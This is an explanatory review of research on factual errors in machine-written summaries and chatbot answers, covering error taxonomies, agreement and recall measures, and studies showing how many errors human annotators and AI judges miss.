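# Which kinds of factual distortion slip past human and AI reviewers

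## What kinds of factual distortion are there, and how is a reviewer's success measured?

A factual distortion is a statement that misstates its source or the world, whether by accident or on purpose. A summary of a court case may name the wrong witness, describe excluded evidence as admitted, or blame a delay on an illness that came afterwards. Newspapers and scientific journals have long employed people to catch such statements before publication. Researchers and companies now also give the job to an AI judge, a language model that reads a text and reports the errors it finds. A reviewer is any person or model with the task of finding distortions.

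Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Typically, an AI system helps a person review the work, or one model reviews another's output. Reviewers matter because these methods can correct only the errors that at least one reviewer notices.

Many of the terms for kinds of distortion come from research on automatic summarisation. In that research, the source article is the standard for what counts as true, so a checker can compare each sentence of a summary with it.

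### One passage, seven errors

Earlier researchers had mostly sorted summaries into factual and not factual. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorted the errors themselves into seven categories, which later studies borrowed or amended. The scheme starts from the grammar of an event, which has a predicate (usually a verb), participants who do or undergo it, and sometimes circumstances such as time, place and manner. An error can affect any of these parts or the links between statements, or it can be a statement that nothing in the source confirms.

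Their illustration is a short passage about vaccines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the outbreak of 2014. To produce it, scientists first had to sequence the virus's DNA, then pick out candidate vaccines, and only then run successful trials. Scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have begun. Each category corresponds to a different way of spoiling this passage, here with the examples lightly reworded:

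| Category | Altered statement | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Right participants, wrong action |
| Entity error | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. | Wrong thing in a participant's place |
| Circumstance error | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. | Wrong year |
| Coreference error | "They" doubt that a COVID-19 vaccine will be ready, in a summary that has mentioned no scientists. | Pronoun with nobody to refer to |
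| Discourse link error | Scientists have to show successful human trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. | Real steps, wrong order |
| Out-of-article error | China has already started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. | No mention of China in the passage |
| Grammatical error | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. | No meaning to check |

Some categories are much more common than others. Pagnoni and colleagues had people annotate 2,250 summaries by then-current models and found at least one error in 60 percent of them. Entity errors appeared in 36 percent of the faulty summaries, out-of-article errors in 27 percent, and discourse link errors in only 3 percent. A reviewer who missed every discourse link error would therefore have lost very little on the overall score.

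### Material from the source, material from outside

The wrong year in the table, 2014, appears in the passage as the year of the outbreak. Researchers call such an error intrinsic because it misuses material in the source. An extrinsic error adds material that the source lacks, as the statement about China does. If the source neither contains nor implies a statement, the error is an unsupported addition, though the statement may still be true. A reviewer checking against the article must therefore flag the claim about Chinese trials, even if one checking against the news might rightly accept it.

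Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, paid people to insert a single error into accurate news summaries. One summary valued a drug seizure at more than $105 million, and an annotator changed the figure to $250 million. The error is intrinsic because the number 250 does occur in the article, as a weight of cocaine in kilograms. A reviewer who searches the article for the number will find it and may move on, whereas a search for an invented figure would find nothing.

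Studies disagree on how this distinction relates to the seven categories. A survey, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), classes predicate, entity, circumstance and coreference errors as intrinsic and additions as extrinsic. But when Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) inspected the annotated summaries in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, they found both intrinsic and extrinsic entity errors, even though the scheme has a separate category for outside material. It makes better sense to classify every error in two ways, as Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023) did in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, by which part of the statement is wrong and by whether the wrong part came from the source.

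The mix of intrinsic and extrinsic errors varies widely by task. In the chat summaries that Zhu and colleagues annotated, intrinsic errors dominated for every model except GPT-3. In summaries of whole books, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that 95 percent of errors were extrinsic and 5 percent intrinsic, averaged over six models. A detection rate from one setting therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the other.

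### What the broad categories hide

One label can cover distortions that a reader would consider quite different. In one exchange from the data of Zhu and colleagues, Lucas is waiting at an airport, which he has phoned to ask about flights, while Vanessa tries to get a ticket. "Vanessa is waiting at the airport" is an entity swap because it names the wrong person. "The airport has phoned Lucas" would be a role swap because it names the right participants but exchanges their roles. Pagnoni and colleagues classify both as entity errors, so a high detection rate for "entity errors" could come entirely from wrong names, even if reviewers missed every role swap.

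The label for a given error also varies between studies. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) checks chatbot answers against the web instead of a given article. ("Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a false or unsupported statement by a language model.) Its example of a relation error swaps two roles, so that the footballer Lionel Messi acquires the club PSG. It also classifies a wrong birth date as an entity error, while the 2021 scheme would more naturally classify a wrong time as a circumstance error.

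People also classify number errors inconsistently. When Ma and colleagues asked annotators for a circumstance error, many changed a quantity instead, and the researchers relabelled these edits as entity errors. Numbers deserve their own category, if only because people get them wrong so often. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), which classified errors from published corrections, found 121 word errors, 79 number errors and 30 errors of whole phrases, so numbers made up about a third of the total.

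Negation reverses a statement with a single word, as in "the FDA did not approve the Ebola vaccine". Pagnoni and colleagues class this as a predicate error, as they do replacing one verb with another. They class changes of certainty as circumstance errors, along with wrong dates and places. For example, "a COVID-19 vaccine will not be ready this year" turns the scientists' doubt into a flat prediction. Changes of scope do not clearly fit any of their categories. If a summary turned "scientists say" into "all scientists say", one annotator might label it a wrong attribute of a participant and another an unsupported addition.

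*LongNovel* (2026), a more recent benchmark (a fixed test set for comparing systems), separates several of these. It tests whether models can find errors in summaries of long Chinese and English fiction, and it uses eight error types, including separate ones for numbers, negation, order and cause. It still classes role swaps as entity errors.

| Distortion | Pagnoni and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues | *LongNovel* |
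|---|---|---|---|
| Role swap | Entity | Relation | Entity |
| Negation | Predicate | Whole contradictory sentence, in their example | Logical inversion |
| Wrong order of events | Discourse link | No category of its own | Temporal |
| Unsupported cause | Discourse link | No category of its own | Causal |

These differences in how studies classify errors change their results. Tang and colleagues compared two research teams' annotations of the same machine-written summaries. Even after they converted both sets to common categories, the distributions of error types differed dramatically, partly because of the conversion. Two figures for "entity errors" are comparable only if both studies count the same mistakes as entity errors.

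### Errors between clauses

An entity swap is an error within one clause, so a reviewer can catch it by comparing that clause with the matching passage in the source. Causal-link and temporal-order errors are in how clauses are related, and each clause may be true on its own.

In the airport exchange, Vanessa will book the flight that leaves at 9:45 in the evening, and students are returning from their holidays. One of the summaries wrongly joins these two true statements with "because". In the source, the returning students are the reason the other flights are full. *Causal* errors in *LongNovel* include linking unrelated events in this way, swapping cause and effect, and replacing a real reason with an irrelevant one. A *temporal* error there scrambles the order of two or more events.

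Checking each clause in turn will not find errors in the order of events. A reviewer who checks the events in a ten-event summary one at a time makes ten comparisons, but there are 45 pairs of events whose order could be wrong. Many of those orders are implied only by which sentence comes first.

Research has paid less attention to errors of cause and order than to other kinds. BUMP has no category for them. Tang and colleagues dropped discourse errors from their comparison because they were uncommon and absent from most of the datasets. *HAD* (2025) groups mistakes in the order of cause and effect with confused individuals and omitted details under a broad "factual inference error". These errors are rare partly because of the test material. One of the two news collections behind the 2021 figures has single-sentence summaries, which cannot contain a broken link between sentences. Zhu and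 colleagues found that the share of discourse errors rose from 11.3 percent for chats to 24.0 percent for meeting transcripts, whose summaries have longer sentences and more causal relations. Their discourse errors include stray pronouns as well as false links, so the rise is not due to causal errors alone.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a text has 1,000 sentences, 60 of them faulty. A reviewer flags 50 sentences and is right about 30. Recall is the share of faulty sentences that the reviewer flags, here 30 of 60, or 50 percent. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are faulty, here 30 of 50, or 60 percent. A reviewer who flags more sentences will usually find more errors but also raise more false alarms, so higher recall tends to come with lower precision. Many studies combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 0.55 here.

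Plain accuracy would overstate how well this reviewer did. The 30 correct flags and the 920 sound sentences correctly passed give an accuracy of 95 percent, but a reviewer who flagged nothing would score 94. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of flagging nothing by averaging the share of faulty sentences flagged (50 percent) and the share of sound sentences passed (920 of 940, or 98 percent). By this measure, the reviewer scores 74 percent, and one who flagged nothing would score 50. Flagging everything also scores 50, which is why Tang and colleagues list that figure as the trivial baseline.

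All of these measures presuppose that someone knows which sentences are faulty. Often nobody does, and researchers ask instead how far reviewers agree with each other. Let two annotators, A and B, read 1,000 sentences. Each flags 50, and 10 of the flags coincide:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| A passes | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

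They gave the same verdict on 920 sentences, a raw agreement of 92 percent. Most of that is cheap. Two people who each flagged 5 percent of the sentences at random would both flag a given sentence with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so that chance alone yields 90.5 percent. An agreement coefficient measures what lies beyond chance. The best known, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved:

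κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the conventional scale, which *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* reproduces, anything up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it accepts any number of annotators and missing data. Fleiss's kappa also handles more than two annotators. Some agreement coefficients are weighted to give partial credit for near misses. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, argue that weighted coefficients may suit many annotation tasks better, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

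Real data show a pattern similar to the invented example. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), annotators checked chatbot answers to medical questions, section by section. Pairs of annotators agreed 85 percent of the time, yet alpha was only 0.15. Both annotators found nothing wrong in 82 percent of the comparisons, and both found an error in only 2 percent. Alpha can also be low despite high agreement when most sections contain errors. When two medical experts reviewed the same section from a pool of suspect ones, they agreed 81 percent of the time, nearly always that there was an error. Their alpha was 0.05, with a margin of uncertainty that included zero.

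The low kappa is informative for rare errors. Of the 90 sentences that A or B flagged, both flagged only 10. Some researchers distrust coefficients that fall so low when raw agreement is high, and this tendency makes it hard to compare kappas between a common kind of error and a rare one.

### Agreeing, finding and naming

Studies often use a single number to measure three separate things: whether reviewers agree that something is an error, whether they find it, and whether they name its category correctly.

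Annotators can agree often without detecting any errors. If A and B both overlook every role swap, each one counts as agreement. Agreement can be low either because one annotator missed an error that both would have recognised, or because the two saw the same sentence and judged it differently. Cecil and Freedman separated these causes by splitting the work into two stages. First-pass annotators and an AI judge, GPT-5, searched for candidate errors, and then other people, the adjudicators, decided whether each was real. The adjudicators upheld most of the candidates, which suggests that the first-pass annotators differed more because they overlooked errors than because they judged them differently. The adjudicators also disagreed among themselves, so some of the disagreement does come from differences in judgement.

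How the error is presented to annotators also matters. *LongNovel* reports an agreement of 0.902 between two annotators on whether a summary contained an error. The annotators saw each faulty summary beside a correct version and had no time limit. Their score shows that the errors are clear when readers can compare the two versions, but it doesn't estimate how many errors a reader would find with only the faulty one.

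Annotators agree less about what type of error a sentence contains than about whether it contains one. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, six pairs of annotators reached kappas of 0.39 to 0.59 on whether a sentence was wrong, and 0.25 to 0.44 when the category counted too. Mishra and colleagues, who also used Cohen's kappa, report agreement of 75.1 percent on detection and 60.3 percent on the exact type. The annotators behind the 2021 scheme showed a similar drop. A study that credits reviewers only when they choose the right category will therefore undercount the errors they find.

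Crediting a bare verdict, by contrast, can overstate a reviewer's success, since a reviewer can condemn a text for the wrong reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared AI judges with clinicians on whether medical chatbot answers were complete. When model and clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same core omission in only 24.6 percent of cases and entirely different concerns in 30.2 percent. The study covers omissions rather than false statements, but the same problem applies to both. *LongNovel* guards against it in its figures for each type of error by counting a hit only if the model's stated reasoning identifies the error described in the answer key.

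### Planted and natural errors

Measuring a reviewer's recall requires knowing how many errors a text contains. The surest way to know is to insert the errors on purpose, which is called planting them. BUMP's annotators planted errors in 889 news summaries, changing as little as possible each time, so the untouched summary serves as a control. Planting a particular kind of error is less reliable. When the task prescribed a category, 16 percent of the edits did not match it, and the researchers had to relabel them by hand.

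A natural error is one that a writer or model made without being told to. Lists of natural errors are incomplete because they include only the errors somebody noticed. Cecil and Freedman widened their list by pooling the errors that several annotators and GPT-5 suspected before adjudication. Of the 834 sections in their pool, 389 were there only because GPT-5 had flagged something. Errors that every contributor missed were still generally left out of the count, which makes each contributor's recall look higher than it is. Published corrections are even more biased in this way, since they include an error only after a reader, a source or the writer has spotted it. If everybody regularly misses some kind of distortion, collections of natural errors will make it look rare.

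Planted errors avoid that bias, but they may not resemble the errors that occur naturally. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) found that they often did not, and that automatic detectors trained on artificial errors performed poorly on the errors summarisation models made. Planted errors can also be harder to detect. Ma and colleagues tested how reliably automatic metrics ranked a sound summary above a faulty one, where guessing gives 50 percent. The metrics scored 50 to 70 percent on the human-planted errors, compared with 70 to 84 percent on earlier collections of model-written summaries.

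*HalluPeer* (2026) reports more encouraging results on whether training on planted errors transfers to natural ones. The detector it describes was trained only on planted errors in scientific peer reviews. On 1,161 authentic reviews, it found all 20 errors that human annotators had identified but wrongly flagged 22.1 percent of the sound material, for a balanced accuracy of 89 percent. If each error was in a separate review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, which gives a precision of roughly 7 percent. Its perfect recall was also measured only against the errors that the annotators found.

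## On which kinds of error do human annotators disagree?

Disagreements between annotators who read the same text are a first clue to which errors are easy to overlook. Researchers usually publish one agreement figure for all errors together, but two studies allow a comparison between kinds of error: the 2021 study that the seven categories come from, and a study of computer-written basketball reports.

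For the 2021 study, Pagnoni and colleagues hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three annotators independently judged each of the 4,942 sentences in the 2,250 summaries, with the article and the rest of the summary in view. They decided whether the sentence was factual and, if it wasn't, chose one or more categories of error. To qualify, annotators had to pass a test that covered every category. During the main task, the researchers also included sentences they had deliberately corrupted with negations, swapped pronouns, scrambled words or material from another article, and they blocked anyone who judged fewer than half of these correctly. None of the corrupted sentences had a false cause or a wrong order of events, so an annotator who missed all such errors could have kept working.

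The three annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual. Their kappa on the category of error was 0.39, calculated only from sentences that all three had judged faulty. The second figure therefore measures how far annotators agree on the type of error once they have all noticed one.

The researchers also compared the majority verdict with one expert's and found a kappa of 0.86. A majority vote cancels out isolated slips, so it can match an expert better than the annotators match each other. However, the comparison covered 201 sentences from only 20 summaries. At the rates in the full data, about 12 of those summaries would be faulty and fewer than one would contain a discourse link error, so the high kappa is almost no evidence about errors of cause and order.

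### Overlooked or relabelled

Pagnoni and colleagues looked at cases where two annotators chose the same category and the third chose something else. When the majority saw a coreference error, the dissenter chose "no error" 69.7 percent of the time. Dissenters also often chose "no error" when the majority saw other kinds of error, except out-of-article errors, but at much lower rates.

The typical case is a pronoun of the right number and gender that refers to nobody named in the summary. An annotator who has just read the article knows who "they" are and supplies the missing name without noticing. Annotators overlooked this error even though the instructions described exactly this situation. Someone who had read only the summary would probably have noticed that the name was missing.

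The 69.7 percent is a share of dissents, not a miss rate. It excludes coreference errors that all three annotators marked and those that only one noticed, where the majority verdict was "no error".

Annotators also disagreed about wrong predicates, which dissenters often called out-of-article errors. Dissenters did the same, less often, with wrong circumstances. If a summary of the vaccine passage said that the FDA "funded" the Ebola vaccine, one annotator might call this the wrong verb for what the FDA did, and another might call it a new claim that the passage doesn't support. Both would have caught the error, so this kind of disagreement lowers agreement on categories without lowering detection.

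When the majority chose a discourse link error, dissenters tended to call it a predicate or entity error, but when the majority chose a predicate error, no dissenter called it a link error. If that pattern is real, some false causal links were probably given other labels, and the published count of link errors is too low. But only a few dozen summaries contained a link error, and Pagnoni and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is weaker.

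### Agreement by category in basketball reports

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had annotators mark errors freely instead of judging one sentence at a time. The texts were 21 reports of basketball games, averaging 289 words, that computer programs had written from match statistics. Annotators checked them against what happened in the game, using any resource they liked. To qualify, they had to find at least 70 percent of the known errors in a trial text. Of the 18 people who tried, ten made no effort and four failed. Three annotators marked all 21 reports and, by majority opinion, found 418 errors, about 20 per report.

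The table gives the four largest categories. It counts errors whose category at least two annotators agreed on, and shows what the third did.

| Majority category | Errors | All three agreed | Third left it unmarked | Third gave another label or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 105 | 75 (71%) | 21 (20%) | 9 (9%) |
| Number | 184 | 124 (67%) | 42 (23%) | 18 (10%) |
| Word | 80 | 29 (36%) | 27 (34%) | 24 (30%) |
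| Context | 19 | 7 (37%) | 9 (47%) | 3 (16%) |

Word errors include wrong verbs, as when a report describes one team as "out-scoring" another that scored more. A context error leads the reader to a false conclusion. One report praises the Memphis Grizzlies and then says that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points", which implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when he played for their opponents. Context errors are the study's closest category to a false link between clauses, and the third annotator left them unmarked most often. Thomson and Reiter inspected the unmarked cases and concluded that most were real errors that the annotator had missed. The study had only 19 context errors, so two cases more or fewer would move the 47 percent by about ten points.

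Overall agreement on the type of error was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.79. This was partly because the researchers first corrected labels that broke their guidelines, such as a wrong day of the week classed as a word error instead of a name error. They had also kept the categories simple, after annotators in a pilot struggled with more linguistic ones such as "incorrect referring expression".

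Some disagreements remained because the same error can be marked in more than one way. Suppose Lou Williams scored 14 points with 1 rebound and Solomon Hill scored 30 with 6. A report that credits Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds contains either one wrong name or two wrong numbers. The guidelines told annotators to choose the reading with the fewest errors, but two readings can tie. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" can be corrected by changing either the player or the team. Annotators also disagreed about whether a claim about a team's "frontcourt" was false, because some took the word to mean three players and others two.

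### Disputes that discussion can settle

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) has separate labels for disputed cases. Its 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting factual distortions, reviewed machine-written summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", they could label a statement "benign" if it was clearly unsupported but acceptable to a reader because it was true or sensible. They could also choose "questionable" for statements that are not clearly errors and that people may judge differently.

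Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for the two clear labels. It fell to 0.679 when benign statements counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class. Borderline cases therefore account for part of the disagreement, even among specialists. However, the labels record how much a reader would mind the statement, so we cannot use them to determine whether the disputed cases involved names, verbs or causes.

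The annotators worked alone in the first round and discussed their judgments in the second. Agreement in the first round could be as low as 0. Discussion raised it considerably, even though the researchers encouraged annotators to keep their original judgments if they were confident. Bao and colleagues take this to suggest that even experienced professionals can miss errors.

Zhu and colleagues had a similar experience with dialogue summaries. A trial on Mechanical Turk had produced nothing usable, so the team recruited 12 graduate students and put them in pairs. Between a third and two-fifths of the sentences contained an error, so the rarity of errors cannot explain the pairs' modest kappas. Pairs that agreed more on which sentences were wrong did not necessarily agree more on the type of error. The pair that agreed best on whether a sentence was wrong had a kappa of 0.59, which fell to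 0.31 when the category also counted, while the kappa of the pair that agreed worst fell only from 0.39 to 0.34.

Each pair then discussed its disagreements with one of the researchers and corrected plain mistakes. After these discussions, the pairs agreed on 1,340 sentences, or 99.7 percent. This near-complete agreement suggests that many of the disputes came from oversights or misread rules, though the researcher's presence may also have swayed some annotators. Zhu and colleagues do not publish agreement for each category, so we cannot tell which kinds of error needed the most discussion.

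### Too rare to measure

Agreement data would be most useful here for false causes and wrong orders, but these are the categories researchers most often leave out. Tang and colleagues dropped discourse errors from AggreFact, a benchmark that pools nine annotated datasets. When they converted the 2021 labels to their own scheme, they named six categories and put all "other errors" under wrong predicates built from source material, so nobody can recover link errors from the pooled categories. Zhu and colleagues did annotate link errors, but almost no automatic detector could find any, so they merged them into "Others" in their table of detector results instead of giving this worst result its own column.

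A test set with balanced error types avoids this problem. *LongNovel* reports kappas of 0.82 for temporal order and 1.00 for causal links, though its annotators compared paired summaries.

When researchers do keep a rare kind of error, the agreement coefficient is hard to interpret. For *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) hired two doctors to check summaries of medical articles. The doctors gave the same verdict on 93 percent of sentences, but kappa was 0.11. They agreed on the category of error 92 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.10. The researchers attribute the low kappas to the rarity of errors, which affected about 4 percent of the medical sentences.

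That explanation does not work for the legal part of the same study. Two attorneys who checked summaries of US bills agreed on 79 percent of sentences, with a kappa of 0.17. Two linguists who checked news summaries agreed on 91 percent, with a kappa of 0.65. By the formula for kappa, these figures imply chance agreement of about 75 percent for the bills and 74 percent for the news, so errors were about equally common in both, and the attorneys really did disagree more.

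Some researchers prefer coefficients that fall less when errors are rare, such as Gwet's AC1. In Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, the choice of coefficient makes a large difference. They compared an AI judge with labels that clinicians had verified, for events that a model had extracted from hospital records and dated. Only 3.96 percent of the events were errors. Kappa was 0.655 and AC1 was 0.972. The team also reports positive agreement, which ignores everything that both sides passed:

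positive agreement = 2 × (items both flag) / (items A flags + items B flags)

This came to 0.669, close to kappa. Of the three measures, AC1 is the misleading one for judging whether reviewers catch the same errors, because the many error-free events dominate it.

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination that appeared between 2019 and 2024, and found that 27 reported no agreement figure. Of those 27, one used a single annotator per example and seven did not state how many annotators they had, but the other 19 could apparently have reported agreement. Among the other 37 evaluations, the survey classed agreement as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in only 2.

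Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers who find low agreement tend not to publish it, perhaps because they expect peer reviewers to hold it against them. If so, the published figures overstate how consistent annotators are. Figures for agreement by type of error are even scarcer, since 24 of the papers treated hallucination as a single phenomenon and another 12 used only a two-way label.

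### Why agreement is a poor guide to detection

Annotators can rarely agree with each other and still detect errors well as a group. For example, if two annotators each find a different half of the errors in a text, together they find all of the errors without agreeing on any.

High agreement can occur because annotators all missed the same error, as when all three mentally supply the name behind a pronoun with no clear referent. A majority rule hides more errors, because it also removes those that only one annotator noticed.

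The basketball figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors such a rule loses. Suppose that each annotator marks an error of a given kind with probability p, independently of the others. Among errors that at least two annotators mark, the share that all three mark is then

p³ / (p³ + 3p²(1 − p)) = p / (3 − 2p)

For names, this share was 84 of 105, counting those that the third annotator marked under another label, so p is about 0.92. For context errors, it was 10 of 19, so p is about 0.77. The majority rule would then lose about 2 percent of name errors and 14 percent of context errors. The true losses are probably larger, since an error that one person overlooks is likely to be hard for others to spot too. The list of accepted errors would then underrepresent the kinds that annotators find hardest.

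Annotators can also agree that a sentence is faulty while each misses an error the other found. In the news data of Ramprasad and colleagues, a summary said that a book by Jeffrey Silberman had won the Samuel Johnson Prize "for the best book in the English language". One linguist objected that the article never mentions the English language, and the other objected that it never gives the author's first name. Neither mentioned the other's error.

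Different panels may also reach different verdicts on the same summary. Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries on which the 2021 annotators contradicted those of an earlier dataset, XSumFaith, whose three trained annotators had agreed well among themselves (kappa 0.80). Tang and colleagues had to reread the summaries and use their own judgement to decide which panel was right.

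## How many errors do careful annotators miss, and which ones?

Agreement between annotators is only indirect evidence of what they miss. A more direct method is to search the same texts again, more thoroughly, and count the errors the first search missed. Cecil and Freedman did this with chatbot answers to medical questions and found that a single annotator caught about one error in five. In a similar study of short-story summaries, three annotators agreed almost perfectly but still passed 25 of 60 faulty summaries.

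### A second search of medical answers

The medical questions concerned cystic fibrosis and childhood infections and ranged from symptoms to the cost of care. Three chatbots wrote the 541 answers. One of them was told to include a factual error in each of 140 answers, so the data contain both planted and natural errors. The researchers split each answer into sections at its line breaks. Most of their analysis covers the 1,741 sections that contained a medical claim and were read by at least two people.

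The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. They rated the accuracy of each answer as a whole, then judged it section by section. They could mark false claims as well as a wrong degree of certainty, risk or urgency. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, but the professionals could rely on their own knowledge.

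The second search covered the pool of 834 suspect sections. These included the 389 that only the AI judge had flagged and 402 on which first-pass annotators had disagreed with one another. Another 35 were included because a chatbot was supposed to have inserted an error in them, but neither the annotators nor the AI judge had flagged one.

General practitioners and fact-checkers reviewed every section in the pool. The practitioners first judged each section from their own knowledge, then read the comments of whoever had flagged an error. They could change their judgment if they had seen no error or had felt unable to decide. The fact-checkers, who had passed a skills test, had to look for a trusted source, such as a large hospital's website, and judge the section against it. The practitioners found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

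Measured against the practitioners' verdicts, a single first-pass annotator had a recall of 21 percent and a precision of 87 percent. Against the fact-checkers' verdicts, recall was 20 percent and precision 75 percent. When annotators flagged a section, they were usually right, but they passed about four out of five faulty sections. (The AI judge found 71 to 80 percent of them.)

Low recall also helps explain why the annotators' alpha was only 0.15. If two annotators each find a fifth of the errors independently, both will find a given error only 4 percent of the time. With three such annotators, 49 percent of the errors would be found by at least one, but only 10 percent by two or more. In the actual data, only six sections were flagged by every reader.

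All three groups of annotators missed most of the errors, and the medical professionals missed the most. Each range in the table covers the results measured against the two kinds of adjudicator.

| First-pass annotators | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 35–37% | 75–90% |
| Students | 22–23% | 80–89% |
| Medical professionals | 11–12% | 65–80% |

The groups read different sets of sections, so the comparison is only approximate. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the professionals may have found fewer errors because they relied more on what they already knew.

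### How firm is the one-in-five figure?

Many of the missed errors were serious. Practitioners marked a major error in 35 percent of the judgments they made before reading any comments, and a minor error in another 30 percent. A major error was one that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding. At least one annotator or the AI judge had missed each of these errors.

Reading the AI judge's comments led practitioners to acknowledge an error in a further 20 percent of their judgments. For example, one answer listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as possible causes of greasy stools, and the practitioner at first saw nothing wrong with it. The judge's comment explained that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and typically does not cause them. The practitioner then changed the verdict to a major error and wrote, "I was initially wrong".

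But a comment can also persuade a reviewer to accept an error that isn't there. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested a similar risk in *MQM Re-Annotation* by having professional translators review lists of errors in machine translations. The researchers added false entries to some lists by marking random words as major errors. On average, translators left 13 percent of the false entries unchanged for Chinese-to-English texts and 25 percent for English-to-German texts. One translator left 79 percent unchanged.

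If we discard every error that a practitioner accepted only after reading a comment, the number of errors falls by about a quarter and first-pass recall rises to roughly 27 percent at most. A single annotator would still have missed most of the remaining errors.

The annotators and adjudicators also had somewhat different tasks. Cecil and Freedman told first-pass annotators that they did not need to check references, but told adjudicators that citing a wrong or non-existent publication could count as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that adjudicators judged faulty had received a comment about citations. Some of the apparent misses were therefore errors that the annotators had not been asked to look for.

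The pool of errors could, however, make recall look too high, because it generally leaves out errors that every annotator and the AI judge missed. Measured against all the errors in the answers, recall could be lower than 20 percent.

### Faulty answers that seem accurate

The annotators' ratings of whole answers were a poor guide to how many sections were faulty. Answers with more faulty sections tended to get lower ratings, but the correlation was only −0.39. Of the answers with three or more sections that every annotator rated fully accurate, most had at least one faulty section, and several had faults in more than half their sections. Some answers of one or two sections were faulty throughout, and annotators most often rated these "fully accurate" too.

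Patients probably also judge an answer as a whole instead of checking it section by section. If so, their impression that it is accurate is weak evidence that it contains no errors.

### Missed errors in other datasets

To see whether other datasets had similar gaps, Cecil and Freedman re-examined part of the dataset from *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), in which clinical experts had judged 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. They ran their AI judge on these answers and gave practitioners 124 sections on which it disagreed with the experts. In 65 of these, the AI judge had flagged an error where the experts had marked none, and the practitioners upheld 51 of its flags (78 percent). In the other 59, the experts had marked an error that the AI judge had passed, and the practitioners upheld 32 of the experts' markings (54 percent).

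One missed error was the claim that mild bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test in which a needle draws fluid from the womb. A practitioner called this a major error. Another was the claim that patients usually have their feet in stirrups during the procedure, which a practitioner called minor. The original experts were concerned with potential harm to patients, so they may have ignored errors like the stirrups on purpose. For this reason, Cecil and Freedman caution that their check is not an audit of MedExpert by its own standards. The 78 percent figure is the share of the AI judge's extra flags that practitioners upheld, not the share of errors that the experts overlooked.

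The increase was much larger in a dataset of answers that language models had based on supplied documents. For *RAGTruth* (2024), two annotators independently marked the false or unsupported passages in each answer. They agreed on 91.8 percent of answers and 78.8 percent of passages. But when other researchers re-annotated 408 of the answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865, according to *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Yu and colleagues themselves re-annotated 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many errors as in the original labels.

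A stricter standard may account for part of these increases. Yu and colleagues count a statement as an error whenever the documents do not support it, even if it is true. The original annotators may also have given each answer less attention, because they had six answers to check on every page.

In the translation study, some translators reviewed their own earlier annotations, which helps separate oversights from differences in standards. They marked new errors equal to 30 to 41 percent of their original count and deleted only 10 to 11 percent of the old ones. They had probably overlooked the new errors the first time rather than changed their minds about what counts as an error. Translators who reviewed a colleague's annotations added 55 to 59 percent. These figures include errors of grammar as well as meaning, so they do not measure how many factual distortions the translators missed.

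### High agreement on short stories

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested whether annotators who agree closely have found all the errors. They collected 32 short stories by amateur writers from Reddit and had language models write three summaries of each. The stories were short enough for annotators to read in full, and obscure enough that the models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them.

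The researchers first compared annotators from Mechanical Turk with annotators from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Four people from each platform judged the summaries, and a summary passed if at least three of the four approved it. The Mechanical Turk group passed 97 percent of summaries and the Upwork group 64 percent. The researchers did the same task themselves and passed 45 percent. These figures seem to come from only 33 of the 96 summaries, since the researchers passed 55 percent of the full set. Still, the wide gap led them to advise against using Mechanical Turk to check summaries.

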